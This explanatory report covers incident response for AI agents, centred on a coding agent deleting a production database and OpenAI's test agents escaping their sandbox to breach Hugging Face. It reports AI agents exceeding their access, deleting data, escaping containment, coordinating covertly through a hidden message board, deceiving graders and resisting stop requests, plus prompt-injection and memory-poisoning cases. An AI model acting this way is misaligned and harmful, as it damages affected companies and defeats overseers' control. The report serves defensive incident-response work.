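# Incident response and recovery after an AI agent causes harm

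## What incident response is, and what changes when the software is an agent

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that carries out tasks by calling tools that change files, accounts or other systems. An agent can run a bad command itself, while a chatbot can only suggest one to a person, who decides whether to run it.

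An incident is an event in which an agent's actions cause harm, whether or not anyone intended it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an agent tries to delete a database but lacks permission. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor that makes a similar distinction between AI incidents and hazards. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) cites direct harm to the company and its customers.

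Incident response includes containment, which means stopping the harm and keeping it from spreading. Eradication means removing the cause so that the same incident does not recur, and recovery means restoring systems and people, as far as possible, to the state they should be in. Responders then review what happened, usually in a written account called a postmortem. Prevention is everything done beforehand to make an incident less likely, and researchers disagree about whether AI safety work has favoured prevention and neglected recovery.

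### The response cycle

The standard description of incident response comes from Special Publication 800-61, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2012 edition presented it as a cycle of four phases. In preparation, an organisation decides who may disconnect or shut down which systems, and writes procedures for the most likely kinds of incident. In detection and analysis, staff notice something odd, work out whether it is an incident, and estimate its extent. The third phase combines containment, eradication and recovery. In the last phase, post-incident activity, the organisation applies what the responders learned to the next round of preparation.

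Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced that edition with a full rewrite, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. They explain that in 2012 incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a response usually ended within a day or two, so a separate team could treat response as its own job. Incidents now happen often, and recovery can take weeks or months. The new model therefore spreads response across the six "Functions" of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk.

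| Phase in the 2012 cycle | Functions in the 2025 revision |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, and the Improvement part of Identify |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, and the Improvement part of Identify |
| Post-incident activity | The Improvement part of Identify |

Improvement now runs alongside every other activity. A team that learns something useful on the second day of a two-month recovery should share it that day. The revision also drops most of the old how-to material, because techniques change too quickly and vary too much between organisations for one fixed document to cover. Organisations can still use whichever cycle suits them.

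NIST's definition of an incident doesn't fit agents well. It covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", and events that violate the law or an organisation's security and acceptable-use policies. All seven examples that Nelson and colleagues give involve an attacker. When an agent that its owner installed and authorised causes harm, the first part of the definition fits poorly, and the second part applies only if the agent broke an existing policy.

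### An ordinary outage, stage by stage

Responders divide the work before they start on it. In Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter on running large online services, an incident commander keeps track of the overall situation, assigns jobs, and is responsible for any job nobody else has taken. An operations lead applies the fixes, and only the operations team should change the system during the incident. A third person issues updates. An article in the magazine of USENIX, a computing association, adds a planner, who tracks how far the system has departed from its normal state so that the team can restore it later. Nelson and colleagues describe a wider group of participants, including executives who can approve drastic steps such as shutting down a critical service, lawyers, press officers, and the owners of the affected data.

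Cloudflare (2025), a company whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, published a minute-by-minute account of its outage of 18 November 2025, which involved no attacker and no AI agent. One of the company's programs scores how likely visitors are to be bots, using a list of traits that the system rebuilds every five minutes. Engineers had capped the list at 200 traits, well above the 60 or so in use. At 11:05 UTC, staff changed the permissions on a database, which caused the query that built the list to return duplicates. The list grew past the cap, and the software that routes traffic crashed.

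Detection was quick. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, an automated test caught the problem at 11:31, and the team opened an incident call at 11:35. Analysis took much longer. The network kept recovering and failing again because only some of the database machines had received the change, so each new list could be good or bad. The company's status page, which runs on outside infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time, and the team suspected an attack.

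Engineers contained the incident at 13:05 by switching two of the affected services to an older version of the routing software, which had the same fault but did less damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the list was the cause. Several teams were working on different repairs in parallel, and the fastest was a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state. At 14:24 engineers stopped the system from making and spreading new lists, which removed the immediate cause, and tested an old list. At 14:30 they sent the old list to the whole network. Under Google's scheme, the commander would choose between the repairs, the operations lead would send out the old list, and the communications lead would tell customers.

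Recovery took until 17:06. A backlog of people trying to log in overwhelmed the customer dashboard for most of an hour, and engineers had to restart services that the crash had left in a bad state. Cloudflare published its review the same day, with an apology and a list of planned changes, such as checking its own configuration files as strictly as it checks input from users and adding more switches for turning features off everywhere at once. Such lessons take time to put into practice, and on 5 December, Cloudflare reported, another configuration change, made in response to a newly found security flaw, caused an outage of about 25 minutes.

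### What changes with an agent

Much of ordinary incident response also applies to agents. In a post on incident response for AI, Microsoft still recommends putting one person in command, raising the alarm early, and stopping the harm before explaining it. The differences come from how agents behave and what they can access.

Cloudflare's engineers tested an old file, saw the service recover, and deployed the file six minutes later. They could trust the test because their software does the same thing with the same file every time. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so replaying the failure does not verify a fix, as Microsoft notes in its technical guidance. After an agent incident, responders have to repeat the test under varied conditions and then keep monitoring the agent once it is back in service.

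Whether an action is harmful can also depend on facts that the command does not show. Deleting a database is routine if it holds test data and a disaster if a business runs on it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway, the company that hosted the PocketOS database. He argues that people know "production" (the live system) and "staging" (a test copy) mean different things even when the software interface treats them alike, but that agents often get this wrong. In the PocketOS incident, nobody had told the agent to delete a database; it did so while trying to fix something unrelated. To judge how serious an action was, a responder therefore needs the user's instruction and a record of what the target was for, as well as the command.

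Small effects add up as an agent moves from tool to tool. Suppose an agent enters a wrong address in a customer database, triggers an invoice from a billing system, and saves the address to its own memory for next time. Each step looks ordinary in its own system's log. Abdelwahab adds that an agent tends to carry on after a mistake, and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. Responders need a way to link the steps across systems, such as a session number that every log records. Without one, they may correct the invoice but leave the wrong address in the agent's memory.

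An agent can also finish doing damage before a person can respond. According to the OECD entry, the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an allegation that Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, wiped a developer's files. Cloudflare's automated test took three minutes to detect an outage at the company, which is quick by ordinary standards, but both deletions would have finished in less time. Microsoft aims to reduce active harm within the first hour of an AI incident. That target makes sense for a chatbot that keeps producing bad answers, but it is far too slow for a deletion. An organisation therefore has to decide in advance which actions its systems will block or delay automatically.

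Finally, the agent usually has authorised access to the system through a credential, meaning a password, key or token. In the PocketOS case, Abdelwahab explains, the agent found a valid token on the user's machine, and Railway's interface ran the deletion as it would have for any script. An alarm built to catch intruders would not go off in such a case. Microsoft (2026) therefore asks investigators to establish what data an agent was authorised to access and whether it used that authorisation as expected. Google's rule is that only the operations team should change the system during an incident, but an agent with live credentials can keep changing it until someone cuts off its access.

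### Two adaptations of the cycle

Two bodies have adapted the NIST cycle to AI systems. Both documents are guidance, and no organisation has to follow either.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) comes from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards organisation OASIS. The Coalition maps its advice onto NIST's six new Functions, but its plan has five phases that closely follow the old circle. Preparation includes an inventory of every model in use, with a named owner for each. For detection, the Coalition recommends logging the prompt, the model's output, the model version, every tool call, and an identifier that links one session across systems. Investigators especially need the raw output because they may not be able to make the model produce it again.

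Containment depends on how the system is built. If it has a memory, responders reset the memory. If it looks things up in a document store, they quarantine the suspect documents. For an agent, they also disable its tools and restrict what it may do. In the Coalition's sample table of roles, an engineer takes the model offline, and the incident commander is accountable for the decision after consulting the lawyers.

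The framework is weaker on incidents without an attacker. It sorts incidents largely by type of attack, and the entry closest to the PocketOS case, "Rogue Agentic AI", gives the example of an agent that closes a curtain when a user says thanks. The Coalition also advises taking forensic copies before containment, whereas Microsoft puts stopping the harm first. When an agent is halfway through a deletion, Microsoft's order seems safer. Logs that the agent cannot alter would remove much of the conflict, since the evidence would already exist when someone stopped the agent.

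Japan's AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) starts from malfunction. The Institute defines an AI incident as behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds the risk that an organisation or society will accept. That definition needs no attacker. Its proposal, the AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS), lays two measures over the NIST cycle. Observability is how well staff can follow the system's data, internal state and grounds for a decision, and it belongs to detection and analysis. Controllability is how narrowly they can limit the effects of the system's behaviour, and it belongs to containment, eradication and recovery. (The Institute attributes the four-phase cycle to NIST's 2025 revision, but it comes from the 2012 edition.)

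Staff who have only observability can see a fault but cannot act on it. If they have only controllability, they can stop the system but cannot tell which part has failed, so they tend to shut down too much. The Institute worries a good deal about this second case because a full shutdown also halts work that was going well. For agents, it proposes letting responders switch off each external connection, each module and the ability to write to memory separately.

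The Institute would have another AI do much of that switching. An "Incident Judge" would infer the cause of an incident from the logs and a record of the system's components, then choose the smallest containment measure that would work. Separate software would carry out that choice using a list of measures fixed in advance. In one of the Institute's scenarios, a production-planning agent reads an outside report that contains hidden instructions and orders an unauthorised shipment at night. AI-IRS blocks that one order and leaves everything else running. Without AI-IRS, the goods leave the warehouse, and the model's developer and the service provider each deny fault.

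Both bodies keep the familiar order of stages, ask for far more detailed logs than ordinary software needs, and prefer to disable only part of a system where that is enough. Both also see a use for AI in analysing incidents, but they differ on how much authority to give it. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target AI tools for investigation, and it advises running them in isolation. The AI Safety Institute would let its Judge decide on containment. A human commander cannot act within nine seconds, but the Judge would presumably be opaque and unpredictable, as the Institute finds other AI systems to be. The fixed list of measures limits what the Judge could do after a wrong diagnosis, but it does not make a wrong diagnosis less likely.

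Neither approach appears to have had a public trial. The Coalition recommends drills in which teams practise containment and measure their response times, but it provides no results of its own. The Institute calls AI-IRS a conceptual framework and expects implementation guides to follow. It illustrates the benefits with three hypothetical cases, all of which end well when AI-IRS is used.

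## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, from first signal to shutdown

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were not part of any public product. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that the results would show the most the models could do. The agents went to Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, though nobody had told them to attack it.

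The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use in a more restricted form, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage.

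OpenAI argues that its products would have behaved better. When it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That makes a similar incident with a deployed agent less likely, but it does little to change how people respond once one starts. Companies that deploy agents also give them credentials and access to shared services, and rely on on-call staff to decide whether an odd alert justifies stopping work. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing before release.

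### Warnings in May, June and July

The agents worked in isolated virtual computers, many of them without internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. On 12 May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the store, starting with a request for a missing file. The notes grew into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store. Around the same time, some agents used Hugging Face account tokens that the owners had accidentally exposed online, though OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach.

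An internal team noticed part of this in late May, when it saw an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI admits in its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which accompanied the technical report, that the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the board or what it meant.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package store as a message board and a route through the network. On-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. One likely reason is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so hostile behaviour could look like the test working as planned. The responders also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access to the store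 the day before.

The run's traffic knocked the store offline late on 4 July, and the outage led to OpenAI's first full response. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline, preserved its storage, and revoked the agents' credentials. The next day they told JFrog, which develops Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had used. A rebuilt store came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, according to the report's timeline, although the blog post lists the rebuild under 8 July. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July an agent reached the internet again, and by 16:01 the agents had a new message board.

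By the standards of ordinary incident response, much of this was competent. Staff contained the problem within hours, kept the evidence and closed the flaw they had found. But eradication failed because they treated that flaw as the cause, and the agents got out again through another flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about.

Rebuilding the package store also wiped the old message board, but it could not change the research model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the board and the internet were reachable. Its later review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing and exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools did not work. To remove the cause, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model, withdraw the tasks that no model could solve, or keep the evaluation switched off. It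 had no reason to do any of these while it saw the incident as a flaw in the package store.

Two groups of staff had seen the message board before 5 July, so the company already had the information it needed for a better diagnosis. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, though in its blog post of the same day it writes "should have".

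### The breach as Hugging Face saw it

The agents first obtained credentials from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They ran their first command on one of its servers at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later they had administrative access to several groups of servers. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 servers and copied some internal data and four private code repositories.

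Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still did not know whose agents had attacked it. It had detected the intrusion partly with a language model that sorts through its security records to separate real threats from everyday noise. A combination of signals pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face says only that it detected the intrusion that week. Since the agents' activity on its systems ended on 13 July, the detection probably came less than three days after the first theft of credentials.

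Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses that had let the agents in, removed their foothold, and rebuilt the compromised machines. It replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and it checked that its published software was clean. It hired outside forensic specialists, reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and advised users to replace their access tokens. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that a serious signal now pages someone within minutes on any day.

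The replay that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* contains 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. To investigate the intrusion, the company used its own AI agents to rebuild the timeline from the log, list the credentials that the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, including stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose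 and vet such a model before they need one. It does not oppose safety filters on commercial models, and it shared its experience with the providers.

The attacking agents were running with fewer restrictions than the commercial models Hugging Face had tried to use against them. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider use of its models. That should help in a future investigation, but a victim that applies only after a break-in would lose time when it most needs to respond quickly.

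### OpenAI traces the breach to its own agents

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. At the time, OpenAI's agents were still active inside its own research network. The breach disclosure had described a swarm of agents that worked from short-lived sandboxes and appeared to use software built for security research. In hindsight, this description fits OpenAI's own evaluations fairly well, but nobody at the company seems to have made the connection.

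At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package store. The agents continued while staff investigated. At 14:43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines, and at 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account. One of the agents solved its assigned challenge at 17:34, and responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

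Part of this damage came from what the July clean-up had left in place and what the agents had done since. Agents built on a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to make themselves administrators, without having to break in again. After an incident involving many agents, responders therefore have to remove what the agents left behind as well as stop them.

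In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six workloads that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that held messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two. According to Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which summarises a conference talk by OpenAI, that reply made OpenAI realise that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account.

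Each company held evidence that was much more informative when combined with the other's, and they compared it only because OpenAI was trying to get some passwords changed. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July and acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems by the time the two teams connected. The announcement came five days after Hugging Face's disclosure (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told reporters that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

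The full shutdown took longer than stopping the first runs. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere and cut its research sandboxes off from outside networks. It also began a full rebuild of the compromised servers, database and storage. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family of research models had stopped, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July, it halted all training and use of the model behind the breach and of models derived from it.

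On 28 July, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. The next day, staff found another checkpoint from the same family, little used but still available, and shut it down. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, which anyone with access can run again. Research groups save many checkpoints during training, and a shutdown order covers only the copies that somebody has listed. The model inventory that the Coalition for Secure AI recommends would have to include these intermediate copies too.

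The known extent of the harm also kept growing. In late July, OpenAI counted four accounts on four other services that the agents had accessed during the incident. By late September, it had widened its review to other training and evaluation runs and notified dozens of third parties, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The company is looking for earlier cases one month at a time, working backwards from July.

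### Where the time went

The timeline in OpenAI's report gives most events to the minute, so the stages can be compared. Exact times are in UTC. The first row starts from an approximate date because OpenAI dates the internal team's observation only to "around" 26 May.

| Stage | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the message board, then open a security incident | about 26 May | 5 July, 19:50 | about 40 days |
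| Staff rebuild the package store | 5 July, 19:50 | 6 July, 01:16 | 5 h 26 min |
| Agents regain internet access | 6 July, 01:16 | 8 July, 00:06 | 1 day 22 h 50 min |
| Agents obtain the first Hugging Face production credentials | 8 July, 00:06 | 11 July, 04:38 | 3 days 4 h 32 min |
| OpenAI's security tool raises the alert | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 h 25 min |
| Staff begin to stop the runs | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 h 34 min |
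| OpenAI locks the weights | 19 July, 17:37 | 23 July | about 4 days |
| Staff find the stray checkpoint | 23 July | 29 July | 6 days |

About 54 days passed between the internal team's observation and the first stopped run, including 40 before OpenAI opened a security incident. Staff had noticed something odd, so detection in the narrow sense had worked. The failure was in analysis, where someone has to decide that an odd event is an incident and tell the people who can act on it.

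The next largest loss was in detection. OpenAI's staff apparently noticed nothing for eleven and a half days after the agents regained internet access. Cloudflare's engineers learned of their outage quickly because it was causing visible errors. OpenAI's agents had little visible effect on the company's services except on 4 July, when they caused an outage. That was the only event before 19 July that brought a full response.

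In the five and a half hours between the last alert and the first stopped run, the agents read the 956 secrets and took over a machine. That period was less than half a percent of the 54 days. When agents work that fast, a delay that would seem acceptable in an ordinary outage gives them enough time for a second breach.

Weekends may have played a part in the incident. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday, as did most of the intrusion into Hugging Face. This could be chance, since agents run every day of the week and three alerts is a small sample. But an organisation that runs agents at weekends needs someone on duty with the authority to stop them.

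In hindsight, these figures make the early decisions look worse than they may have seemed at the time. The May activity took place in training runs, before the evaluation that led to the breach. A large laboratory also gets many odd alerts. Outsiders cannot tell how unreasonable it was to let the run continue after the 27 June alert without knowing how many similar alerts came to nothing.

The account of the missed warnings also comes almost entirely from OpenAI. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour over six days at the company. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

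### New rules for escalation and shutdown

OpenAI already had a response plan for AI safety incidents, but the agents' behaviour did not clearly belong to any one team. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes how OpenAI first saw the breach mainly as a security problem and later as misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways OpenAI did not intend. The incident of 5 July needed both security responders to find the vulnerability that let the agents in and alignment researchers to work out why the models were looking for one.

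The company is now adding a protocol for misalignment to its plan. It will define which behaviours staff must escalate, how to respond at each level of severity, and which security, safety and other teams must take part. Behaviours to escalate include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls. The internal team had seen the first two by late May, so under these rules its observation should have been escalated.

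A separate part covers decision rights, or who may make which decisions during an incident. These decisions include pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, coordinating notices to affected parties, and approving a return to service. The last matters most because the evaluations resumed on 7 July with the underlying problem still in place. The published version does not assign the decisions to particular jobs or set a standard of evidence for a restart. Much of it still describes what OpenAI intends to do.

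OpenAI has expanded its use of automated monitors that read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

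On 27 June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, it would have stopped unless they could show that the alert was false. The rule only helps if the alert counts as severe, and a network scan during a hacking test might not. Pausing can also delay valuable work. After the incident, OpenAI suspended some training of its newest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Staff need to know in advance that the company will support them if they stop valuable work and the alert turns out to be harmless.

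The two half-hours could also add up to an hour before anyone pauses the run. A pause at that point would have come soon enough on 19 July to prevent the theft of the 956 secrets, which happened 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. It would have come too late on 11 July, when an agent posted the first stolen Hugging Face credentials on the shared message board 26 minutes after obtaining them. OpenAI is building tools to stop every run of a given type at once, and to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page. For severe cases, it eventually aims to shut runs down without a human decision.

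### Would current monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI also writes that its current monitors, had they been running in July, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before the incident, it was already monitoring many training runs and most of its internal coding agents in this way, but not these evaluations. It now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, which closes that gap whether or not its claim about July is right.

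The claim is a judgement made with hindsight. OpenAI used its findings from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, then tested them on material from that same incident. Monitors prepared this way should do well on that test, but they might do worse on agents that misbehave differently or reveal less in their reasoning. The reasoning of the agents in this case was unusually easy to read, and they wrote openly about trying to deceive the automated graders.

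A fairer test would run the monitor on the July records exactly as it stood on 7 July, before anyone knew about the breach. If it raised the alarm in time, only coverage was missing. If only the improved version did, the claim would rest on knowledge that nobody had at the time. The improved version also needs testing on incidents that were not used to improve it. OpenAI's review of earlier months could supply some, provided staff set them aside before adjusting the monitor further and let an outside group choose which to use.

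Researchers would also have to count false alarms over several weeks of ordinary evaluations. A monitor that sends alerts constantly will give early warning of almost any breach, but the people on call will soon stop taking it seriously. Finally, OpenAI could stage a harmless imitation of the agents' behaviour in a live evaluation, without telling the staff on duty, and measure how long they take to pause the evaluation. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach, and responders traced it to the right evaluation, so a test that ended at the alert would leave out the step that failed.

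## Stopping the agent and limiting the spread

Containment starts with an alert and ends when the agent can do no more harm, directly or through something it has left behind. OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the right evaluation but let that evaluation continue, so containment depends on who has the authority to stop an agent as well as on the available controls.

### From the alert to the first switch

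Ordinary software often fails with a clear symptom, such as a crash, but an agent that has misread its instructions may get a normal result from every tool it calls. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends monitoring each stage of an agent's work separately. A monitor might look for a burst of tool calls, or for commands in a tool result that should contain only data. In one of the paper's examples, an email search returns a message telling the agent to delete a project folder. Most of the paper's signals are meant to catch attackers, so they may miss an agent's own mistakes.

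Whoever receives the alert has to decide whether it is a real incident, a false alarm or a "benign positive", which is an approved activity such as a planned security test. These categories come from *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. OpenAI's staff may have treated the alert of 27 June as a benign positive. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, tells responders to ask whether the incident is still going on and whether the agent has broad permissions. If both are true, there is a strong case for stopping the agent before investigating further.

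An organisation should settle who may stop what before an incident occurs. *Deployment Corrections* describes the Andon cord, which any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to pause the line. Giving many people this power allows faster decisions, but only if someone uses it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts how, for more than twenty minutes, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator and none of them pressed the marked stop button. Larger decisions need a clearer separation of roles. Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, proposes that technical experts diagnose the problem while accountable officials decide whether to halt access to a model. This separation makes sense over a day or two, but it is too slow for stopping a single task.

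Telling the agent to stop is unreliable. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes tests of five agents from three vendors, in which the system an agent was using could ask it to leave, slow down or pass on a warning. Compliance depended strongly on the model. The tests did not show that agents could act on a request to slow down, and no agent passed on the warning. Reliably stopping an agent requires controls that work without its cooperation, such as killing its process and revoking its credentials. *AIR* (2026) builds containment into the agent itself, but that also relies partly on the agent's reasoning.

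*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, freezing job queues, and taking snapshots of the agent's sandboxes. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, also starts with credentials and outgoing traffic, then stops automatic forwarding, makes shared storage read-only, and isolates the machines. Credentials come first because a stolen password works from any machine and, as Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* points out, an agent with cloud account credentials can delete the backups too. Outgoing traffic comes next because nobody can recall data once it has left.

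These early steps destroy little evidence because they act on the services around the agent and leave its own machine alone. Restarting or wiping that machine can destroy evidence, so responders should first save the logs, the conversation history, the documents the agent retrieved and a copy of its memory. Xiyue adds the model version and the full sequence of prompts and outputs. Suspending a virtual machine preserves the contents of its working memory, which would be lost if it were switched off.

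### A graded set of measures

*Deployment Corrections*, by O'Brien and colleagues, asks what a developer should do if a model proves dangerous after release. Most public work on dangerous models at the time dealt with testing before release. Shutting a model down can break customers' products and drive those customers to competitors, so a company with no other option may hesitate to act. The paper therefore sets out five groups of measures that developers can combine: restricting users, limiting how often they can use the model, removing capabilities or features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down.

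The list includes limits on tools and autonomy, but not revoking an agent's credentials or cutting its network access. Those two measures come from ordinary security practice and are usually the responsibility of whoever runs the agent. The table lists both sets of measures from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves running | Cost to innocent users |
|---|---|---|---|
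| Pause one task | The agent's next step in that task | Its other tasks, and programs it has already started | One person's work waits |
| Remove a tool | One kind of action, such as writing to a database | Every other tool, including any that reaches the same data | People who need that tool lose it |
| Revoke credentials | Access to systems that check those credentials | Work on the agent's own machine, and access through other credentials | Other programs that share the credentials fail |
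| Cut network access | Sending data out and reaching other systems | Damage to local files | Tasks that need outside services fail |
| Restrict users or features | Misuse by certain people, or one dangerous function | Agents run by everyone else | Blocked users may have done nothing wrong |
| Return to an earlier model | Behaviour that only the newer model shows | Tools, credentials, memory and scheduled jobs | Users lose newer abilities, and their products may behave differently |
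| Full shutdown | All new output from the copies the developer controls | Programs already started, and copies of the model elsewhere | Everyone loses the service |

The order is approximate, because revoking a credential that a whole company shares can do more damage than blocking one user. Pausing the agent may also not be enough, because agents often write and start programs that keep running after the model stops. Responders have to stop those programs as well.

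If an agent misuses its tools, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests switching it to read-only tools and requiring human approval for high-impact actions, so that people can still use it to look things up. This works less well if the agent has a command line, since it can often use that to carry out the restricted actions.

Revoking an agent's credential may also fail to stop sub-agents that are doing parts of its work under their own credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes linking these credentials so that revoking one cancels every credential derived from it. Without such links, responders have to find each one. The proposal would also let the parties narrow an agent's permissions when stopping its work completely would cause a large loss.

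A company can restrict a group of users only if it can identify them. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Perez explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Even a narrow restriction can cause difficulty for the people it affects. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* mentions that a company called Belo lost access to Claude without a clear explanation.

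In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers reduce the disruption from a shutdown by arranging fallbacks in advance with customers whose services affect safety. A fallback could be an earlier model, software without AI, or a human operator. Developers can also keep the service open to a list of approved customers, but this may not be safe. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, attackers bypass a model's filters, and the company shuts out everyone because the attackers could take over approved accounts.

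*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (IAPS, 2024) repeated the toolkit and added that it needs thresholds for action and continuous monitoring. An article in Tech Policy Press (2024) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still lacked detailed plans for incidents after release. It also noted that developers can do little once a model's weights are public.

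Anthropic's withdrawal in June 2026 publicly tested part of the approach, though it began with the most severe measure. The company restored access in stages and brought Fable 5 back worldwide on 1 July, after training a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so the case provides little evidence about models that customers have come to depend on, which worry O'Brien and colleagues most.

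Perez examined 40 laws, standards and other AI governance documents. Seven contain binding requirements on stopping AI systems, but none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may start again.

### What survives a change of model

Replacing the model changes only the part of the agent that chooses actions. Suppose an agent wrongly records in its memory that a customer has approved a new bank account, then schedules a program to send money there every Friday. A new model will read that record and may treat it as true. The program will send the money even if no model is running.

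Problems that survive in memory are especially awkward because the next model is meant to rely on it. Matsuoka cites experiments in which researchers hid instructions in documents and web pages to make assistants save false memories. With one model, up to 99.8% of the attempts succeeded. Startup instructions, add-on "skills" and copied credentials can also carry a problem forward.

Problems can spread from one agent to another through shared storage, as happened with the key material in OpenAI's package store, or through messages between agents. Looking at one type of agent at a time can understate the risk.

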